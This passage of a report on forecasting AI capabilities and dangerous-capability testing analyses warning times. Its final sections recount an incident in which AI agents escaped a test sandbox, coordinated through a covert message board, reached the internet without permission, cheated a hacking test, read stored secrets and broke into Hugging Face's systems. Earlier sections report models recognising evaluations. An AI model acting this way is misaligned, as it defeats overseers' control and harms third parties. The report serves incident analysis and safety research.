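Other researchers looked for faint signs of an ability in weak models. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Shengding Hu et al., 2023) had small models attempt each problem repeatedly until they passed, to measure success rates far below 1%. It predicted the coding performance of a model with 2.4 billion weights to within 0.05% before the model was trained. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell et al., 2024) trained small models directly on the task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this was enough to predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability without such training. That range is useful but short, since it covers only two doublings of compute.

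Some sudden jumps in test performance remain even with better scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on several tests stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved. The pattern persisted under scoring that gave partial credit.

These methods work when the researcher already knows which task to test and the next model differs from the last mainly in scale. The largest break in the trend since then came from a change in method, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful outputs) to work through a problem at length before answering.

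### The length of tasks that models can complete

Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), an independent evaluator, measures AI progress using the time that tasks take human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take experts four hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

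METR's researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run each model around eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In simplified form, for a task that takes a person t hours and a model with horizon h:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

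The exponent b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A horizon at 80% reliability is therefore much shorter than one at 50%, so comparing two forecasts requires checking which reliability level each uses.

The 2025 paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, a horizon of around 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the best model in November 2025 would have had a horizon of about two hours. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four OpenAI and xAI models from 2025 were one to three months ahead of the predicted curve. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was much further ahead, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure METR's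 David Rein explained in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Based on those two Claude models alone, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, an alarm set two doublings below a dangerous task length would give seven months of warning instead of fourteen.

The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Long tasks are expensive to write and to time on people, so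 good ones are scarce just as the horizon is growing fastest.

Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that the work is useful. A study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can compare models that were never given the same tests and can remain useful for longer than any single set of tasks. Epoch fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a record on release. Using data from 1 September 2026, it found that the record had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

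In Epoch AI's published figures, the 2024 break took about three months and a second model to show up clearly, even against a trend line fitted in hindsight. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, about four points above the older trend. That was still inside the 90% range for the next record-setting model, about 127 to 138, so a cautious analyst could have attributed it to chance. The full o1 model scored 142.7 in December, well above the top of its range, about 139. The old trend would not have reached that score until early 2026. The earlier scores had given no sign of the break.

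Anthropic announced its newest model on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and Epoch AI's newsletter gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 two days later. The old trend line gives 168 for that week, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, and its score was at the top of the range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The two scores could be the start of a faster trend or the result of chance, and the 2024 case suggests that waiting for certainty would use up several months of warning.

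*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, splits the trend in frontier AI capabilities by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic's acceleration came from a method OpenAI already had, and is not evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development or a reason to expect a third acceleration.

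Epoch AI's report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found faster progress with reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Progress on WeirdML V2 followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions.

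### Pretraining loss

A third series looks at models before reinforcement learning. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it does:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss is 0.51. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record and proposed that developers use the measure in shared safety standards.

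In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain at METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

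The acceleration's implications for ability are much less clear, because loss and the capability indices broke from their trends at different times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The ECI rose from 126 to 153 over the same period. Anyone watching loss alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. In early 2026, loss began to fall faster, but the ECI and METR's capability index showed no matching break from trend, according to Techkoll.

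Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the first half of this point using OpenAI's models. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. The figures below are from that paper, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
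|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but came third on the index. A limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, discusses Kaplan's further worry that a limit on pre-training would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

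There are several explanations for the 2026 break. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Anthropic's curve is some evidence against a pure artefact, since its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. But the change in Anthropic's curve is less distinct, and the two companies use different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A real but smaller acceleration across the industry, combined with OpenAI catching up, would fit both curves.

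METR researchers also have a hypothesis for why the indices didn't move with loss. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model produces while working on a problem. This skill would raise benchmark scores without affecting loss, so a company could improve one measure without the other.

The advantage of loss as a warning sign is that a developer can measure it as soon as pre-training ends, before reinforcement learning and well before release. Outsiders have not yet benefited from this, because OpenAI did not publish its loss record until 22 November 2026, nine months after the break that METR found in it. Noticing the break, the first step in responding to it, therefore took the public nine months.

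### An average score and one dangerous skill

Even a perfect forecast of the ECI or of loss would not show when a model will be able to do a particular dangerous thing, because averages hide jumps in individual abilities. Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 tests, and a new model scores 85% on a pathogen-design test where the previous model scored 5%, with no change on the other tests. The index would rise by only two points, and a reader who saw only the index would think the release was ordinary.

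To use a general capability score to predict when a skill will appear, a forecaster needs to know the score at which it appears. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the loss axis of OpenAI's chart. Uncertainty about where a skill falls can matter more than uncertainty about the trend. For example, if experts expect a skill to appear at an ECI between 160 and 180 (invented numbers), their forecast spans 17 months even if the index rises by exactly 14 points a year.

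High averages can also hide weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index. A forecaster who took the top score to mean general competence would have expected AI to do office work well too early, and could still have underestimated how soon it would be able to hack.

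### How forecasters did

People's forecasts might be more accurate than extrapolating any single trend, because people can combine several trends with their own knowledge. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) tested this on a dangerous skill by surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists before 2030 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to help with practical laboratory problems. Further testing with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so.

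The same experts had given a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, and 1.5%, five times as high, if AI reached that level on the test. They expected this to take at least five years, but it took months at most. Their risk estimates could be wrong, and a test score doesn't show that a novice could make a virus with the model's help. Still, anyone who had planned safeguards around their dates would have started years late.

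Later in 2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked a broader set of predictions that superforecasters and subject experts had made in 2022. Four questions concerned AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. The worst miss was on whether AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025. The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, but both groups underestimated progress.

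Forecasts of practical work, by contrast, have been too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid progress, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

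A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every three and a half months, real work at OpenAI is about a year and a half behind the extrapolated line. Part of the gap comes from converting one measure into another, and part from the work itself, since a company's research is messier than a benchmark task and has no automatic check for success. How reassuring the gap is depends on the danger. The slower figures are probably the better guide to running a research programme without people, because that work is messy. Breaking into a computer is closer to a benchmark task, because the attacker finds out at once whether the attempt worked, and forecasters who relied on expert judgement have more often been surprised by how early that ability arrived.

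## Dangerous-capability tests as an alarm

Forecasters have to guess when a dangerous ability will arrive, but developers can also test for it by giving a model a harmless task about as hard as the dangerous one. Passing such a test is bad news because it means the model has shown the ability. Developers have to test even for abilities they didn't try to produce. Anthropic did not specifically train its July 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, for cyber tasks, and thought any skill it had at them probably came from general improvement.

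### From a threat to a test

Karnofsky (2024) worked through the design of these tests in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A tripwire capability is an AI ability that obliges the developer to delay release or further development until strong protections are in place. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.

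Designing a test starts with choosing a threat. Karnofsky looked for ways a widely available model could plausibly cause more than $100 billion of damage, or would be quite likely to cause more than $10 billion. The damage has to remain likely after people react. Large-scale fraud might not qualify, because banks would spend more on detecting it after the first incidents. The threat also has to require protections that are difficult to build, since a developer can install easy ones at the first sign of danger.

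The capability threshold comes next, and it has to be precise enough to test. Karnofsky complained that phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" in company policies leave a lot open to interpretation. His own threshold for basic weapons is met when an AI can advise a college-educated person with no relevant expertise as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

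Karnofsky then calls the hardest practical test of that ability a limit eval. For basic weapons, novices would attempt safe laboratory tasks as difficult as the real work, some with the model and some without. In a Cold War precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A model that does well on a limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

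Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers also need cheap tests, such as questions whose answers a computer can mark. Each covers something a model would need in order to pass the limit eval. For example, a model that can't answer questions about a laboratory procedure is unlikely to coach a beginner through it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of every 1,000 models have the dangerous ability, and that 95% of those models pass a good, cheap test, as do 40% of the others. Then 10 dangerous models and 480 others fail, so a model that fails has about a 2% chance of being dangerous.

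| Cheap test (invented figures) | Dangerous models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 95% | 40% | 2% | 37% |
| Testers don't draw out the model's full ability | 60% | 40% | 14% | 27% |
| Nearly every model passes | 99% | 95% | 5% | 21% |

If a model fails the good test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 2%. Passing raises the chance only to 37%, which is a reason to run a harder test.

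Developers must also decide how often to test and how much margin to leave for improvement between tests and after release. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows more frequent tests or a different alert level if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. The review scored the policy at 25% for how it accounts for later improvements to a model, and recommended showing the forecasts behind the buffer.

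Testing before public release can still be late. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published its test results on 7 April. The company did hold a 24-hour alignment review before that internal deployment, the first time it had done so. Outside testers also depend on the developer for access to the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI.

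### Which tripwires models have reached

Karnofsky proposed six tripwires. Companies set their own thresholds, so matching their results to his list takes some judgement.

| Tripwire | Costly, decisive test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching a novice to make a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks with and without the model | Anthropic treats a similar but lower threshold as reached |
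| Raising modestly funded state weapons programmes to the level of top experts | Mid-level specialists attempt work that normally takes top experts | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| Raising a modestly funded state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Professional hackers use the model against organisations that have agreed to it | Unclear |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws | Researchers who look for flaws try to find more with the model | Probably reached |
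| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Campaign experts compare the cost of changing a vote with and without AI | Inconclusive |
| Automating AI research or greatly speeding it up | The model attempts the work of AI researchers and engineers | Disputed |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 puts the model at CB-1, the company's level for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky's threshold for the novice threat is higher because it requires the model to be as useful as a human expert and to give the novice a substantial chance of success.

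The company's CB-2 level, which is closer to the second tripwire, means that a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Its November model, Mythos 5.2, didn't reach CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a test in which expert teams had 16 hours to complete a project with the model's help. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict and asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell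 how close the model is to the threshold.

Finding software flaws is the clearest case of a tripwire that models have probably crossed. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its next model could "be misused to cause serious damage" without safeguards. To raise a whole state cyber programme to the top tier, a model would also have to plan and carry out long operations, and finding flaws quickly doesn't prove that it can.

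The dispute about AI research is partly about where to set the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety framework, gives the company's threshold as two years of progress in one year. Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have crossed it. Mowshowitz objects, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At 1.9 times the usual speed, two years of progress take about 12.6 months. The estimate is too rough to show whether the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1's effect on research was in line with current trends, but a steady trend can still cross a threshold.

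### Abilities that a test does not draw out

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to try to draw out a model's full ability in a test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a finding by the evaluator Apollo Research that models which fail on a first try without tools often succeed with better elicitation. A published failure therefore reflects both the model and the testing method, and readers need to know both. In the invented table, a model that fails the test has a 14% chance of being dangerous if elicitation is poor, up from 2%.

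The missing ability comes out of the warning time. Suppose better tools later multiply a model's useful ability by m. In the earlier formula for an alarm set at 1/k of the dangerous level, with ability doubling every d months:

warning time = d × (log₂(k) − log₂(m))

In the earlier example, an alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level gave eight months of warning. Tools that double the model's useful ability cut that warning to four months. Tools that quadruple the ability leave no warning, because the model is already dangerous when the alarm goes off.

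After a model's release, someone can build tools that make it more capable without training a new model. Reasoning models make this easier, because users can often get better results by using more compute on each problem. If a determined attacker would spend $100,000 on an attempt, a $100 test may reveal little about the danger. For persuasion, Karnofsky similarly wants experts to make a serious effort to find the most effective use of the model. A developer can also deliberately draw out more capability than users are likely to get, for example by testing a version without safety training, and treat the difference as a safety margin, but testers can't measure the effect of tools that nobody has invented.

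### Tests that wear out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. In the table's invented example, when nearly every model passes, a pass raises the chance of danger only from 20% to 21%. A failure would still be reassuring, but only about 4% of models fail.

Anthropic ran into this when it tested whether a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the usual safeguards, could run an online influence campaign. The score was in the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the people the model tried to influence were simulated. These are good reasons to doubt that the model had crossed the threshold, but they aren't evidence that it hadn't. An experiment on real volunteers, like the one Karnofsky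 proposed, would address the second problem.

New tests appear more slowly than new models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* reports that the newest automated test for the CB-2 threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from 28 May 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. By 1 September the company had released at least three more models: Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Older tests may still be informative, but a developer that wants its tests to stay that way has to write harder ones before models score near the maximum on the current set.

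Harder tests are also harder to write. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems and found that they match or surpass human experts in a growing number of fields. Once a model answers as well as the people who write the questions, those people may struggle even to mark its answers. Developers then have to rely more on watching what people can do with the model's help.

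### Human trials and the release calendar

A human uplift trial measures how much a model adds to what people can do without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial yet in a physical biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned each to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks represented the skills needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

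Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled results from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

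Participants with models did get further. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Some may have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image to a model despite four hours of training. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

On computer-based tasks, models helped novices far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Average scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Someone who saw only these results would probably overestimate how much the models helped in a laboratory, where people also need manual skill and must recognise when something has gone wrong.

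The laboratory trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and its results came out on 18 February 2026. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants during the trial, the second four days before it ended.

| Anthropic model | Release date in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 63 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
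| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |

The releases in the table, which leaves out the company's Opus models, came 72 days apart on average. The laboratory work took 57 days, so it would just fit between two releases, but publication came 237 days after the first session. If a trial had begun on the day Anthropic released Mythos Preview and kept to the same schedule, its results would have come out on 30 November, three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

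Most of that time came after the laboratory work ended, and a developer could see the results of its own trial well before publication. It could also start with an unreleased model. But recruitment and ethical approval take time before the trial begins, and getting a clear answer when success is rare takes more participants or a longer trial. Full human trials are therefore better for checking whether people are interpreting quicker tests correctly than for clearing each new model. If a trial finds that models with a certain score on a question set give little practical help, developers can use that score to judge later models, until better models or more skilled users make it an unreliable guide.

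### Models that recognise a test

These tests all assume that a model tries as hard and behaves the same way as it would in real use. This assumption is getting weaker because models increasingly recognise tests and their visible reasoning is a less dependable guide to what they are doing. In 96% of cases in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI also reports these findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

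A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic's audit counted only cases where the model's internal workings appeared to connect its awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. In AISI's tests, two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

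Those are tests of what a model chooses to do. Tests of what it can do are more robust in one respect, because a model that recognises the test still can't complete a task beyond its ability. A pass is therefore still evidence that the model has the capability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it if the model might have held back. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance, which is somewhat reassuring, though how much depends on how well the monitoring can detect it.

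### What each result justifies

Supporters of capability tests can point to several cases where the results led to safeguards before release, without waiting for someone to do harm. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reported that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model under stronger protections. In 2026 it limited Mythos Preview to partners working on cyber defence. It then released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass some questions to a weaker model, and restricted the less protected version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

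Cheap tests are also useful when the model fails them. If experienced testers have tried seriously with good tools and the model still can't do something essential to an attack, the developer can reasonably go ahead without the most expensive protections against that attack. The developer still needs to test again when the model or the available tools improve. Failing a biology test is no evidence about whether the model can hack, and a human trial that finds no clear difference is evidence only against effects large enough for the trial to have detected.

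If a model passes an easy-to-run test, that justifies running a harder one and starting work on protections in the meantime, but it doesn't show that the model could help someone carry out a real attack. Passing a limit eval justifies acting as if the model has that ability and holding it back until the protections work.

Inconclusive results are the hardest to act on, and they become more common as models saturate the tests. A 2026 article on gentic.news argues that uncertain measurements bias developers towards concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and that intermediate warning levels would encourage more caution. The bias is plausible wherever a company has to prove danger before it acts, but the Opus 4 case shows that a company can instead take precautions until it has ruled out danger.

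Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial that later found no clear benefit to novices. Anthropic's precaution may therefore have been unnecessary, though the trial was too small to settle that. A false alarm that leads to a filter causes fairly little disruption. Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic set to be cautious, were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Stopping a company's training on equally weak evidence would be far more disruptive. An inconclusive result can therefore justify protections that are quick to add and easy to remove, along with a deadline for the developer to run a better test.

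## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of warning and response

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began during a capability test. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, models that use software tools to work through long tasks, escaped an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems.

Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for the agents' actions and the staff's responses, so readers can measure a real response time. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

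### Signs during training

The trouble began two months before the break-in, while OpenAI was training new research models. On 8 May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It kept trying, and eventually attacked an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. The attack failed but left a file on the service. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a file it lacked. More agents found the notes and added their own, and so came to use the service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

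By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team saw some of this access and also saw an agent using the message board. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board.

OpenAI's table of events has an earlier entry, for 20 April, when agents wrote a file to the service. Staff could have learned little from one file, so 8 May, when an agent tried to get past a restriction, is a fairer starting date.

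The delay also affected the main model behind the break-in, which OpenAI trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that training had rewarded some agents for getting results by forbidden means, which makes a model more likely to use them again. In one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Stopping in late May might therefore have kept the model from learning some of this behaviour, which a stop in July could not do.

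### An alert, a repair and a restart

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning of the research network. On-call staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way through the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

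The agents' activity crashed the service late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI paused several evaluations during the repair.

This halt covered one activity and came six days before the break-in. But the responders focused on fixing a faulty service and did not treat the models as the problem. They closed the route they knew about, rebuilt the service and let cyber tests resume on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

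### The break-in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym after the restart. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. According to their written reasoning, most joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

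Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon they began running their own commands on its servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The attack was already fading by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The lockout is therefore poor evidence of how quickly Hugging Face could have ended the attack while it was at full strength.

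Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used language models to sort its security alerts and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. The company had first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff had to switch to an open-weight model on their own machines, and they advised other companies to have one ready before an incident.

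Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe. A legal power to order a halt, such as the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would have been of little use that week because nobody knew which company to order to stop.

### From the alert to the last copy

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the package service. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, taken control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

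By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running at all. That day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and they locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the model and those derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that had been in light use, so the belief that everything was off had been wrong for several days.

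### Where the time went

The warning time for each sign is the number of days from that sign to 11 July, when the break-in began. The last two columns give the time until OpenAI had fully blocked the evaluation (20 July) and until it had stopped all training and inference of the model (25 July).

| Sign | Warning before the break-in | Days until the evaluation was off | Days until the model was off |
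|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May: an agent attacks the package service | 64 days | 73 | 78 |
| 26 May: a team sees the board and the internet access | 46 days | 55 | 60 |
| 27 June: on-call staff trace an alert to the test | 14 days | 23 | 28 |
| 5 July: responders find the service compromised | 6 days | 15 | 20 |
| 19 July: the alert that led to the stop | None; 8 days late | 1 | 6 |

If OpenAI had responded as fast to the 27 June alert as it did to the one on 19 July, it would have blocked the evaluation by 28 June and stopped the model by 3 July, eight days before the break-in. If it had started on 5 July, it would still have blocked the evaluation five days before the break-in, but it would not have stopped the model until 11 July, the day of the break-in. This comparison somewhat overstates how fast OpenAI would have acted. In late July, it was responding to a break-in at another company and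 had brought in teams from across OpenAI. It is unlikely to have done that for a network-scanning alert in June.

How the 78 days divide into noticing, deciding and carrying out depends on who in the company had to notice.

| OpenAI counts as having noticed when | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal team saw the behaviour (26 May) | 18 days | 54 days | 6 days |
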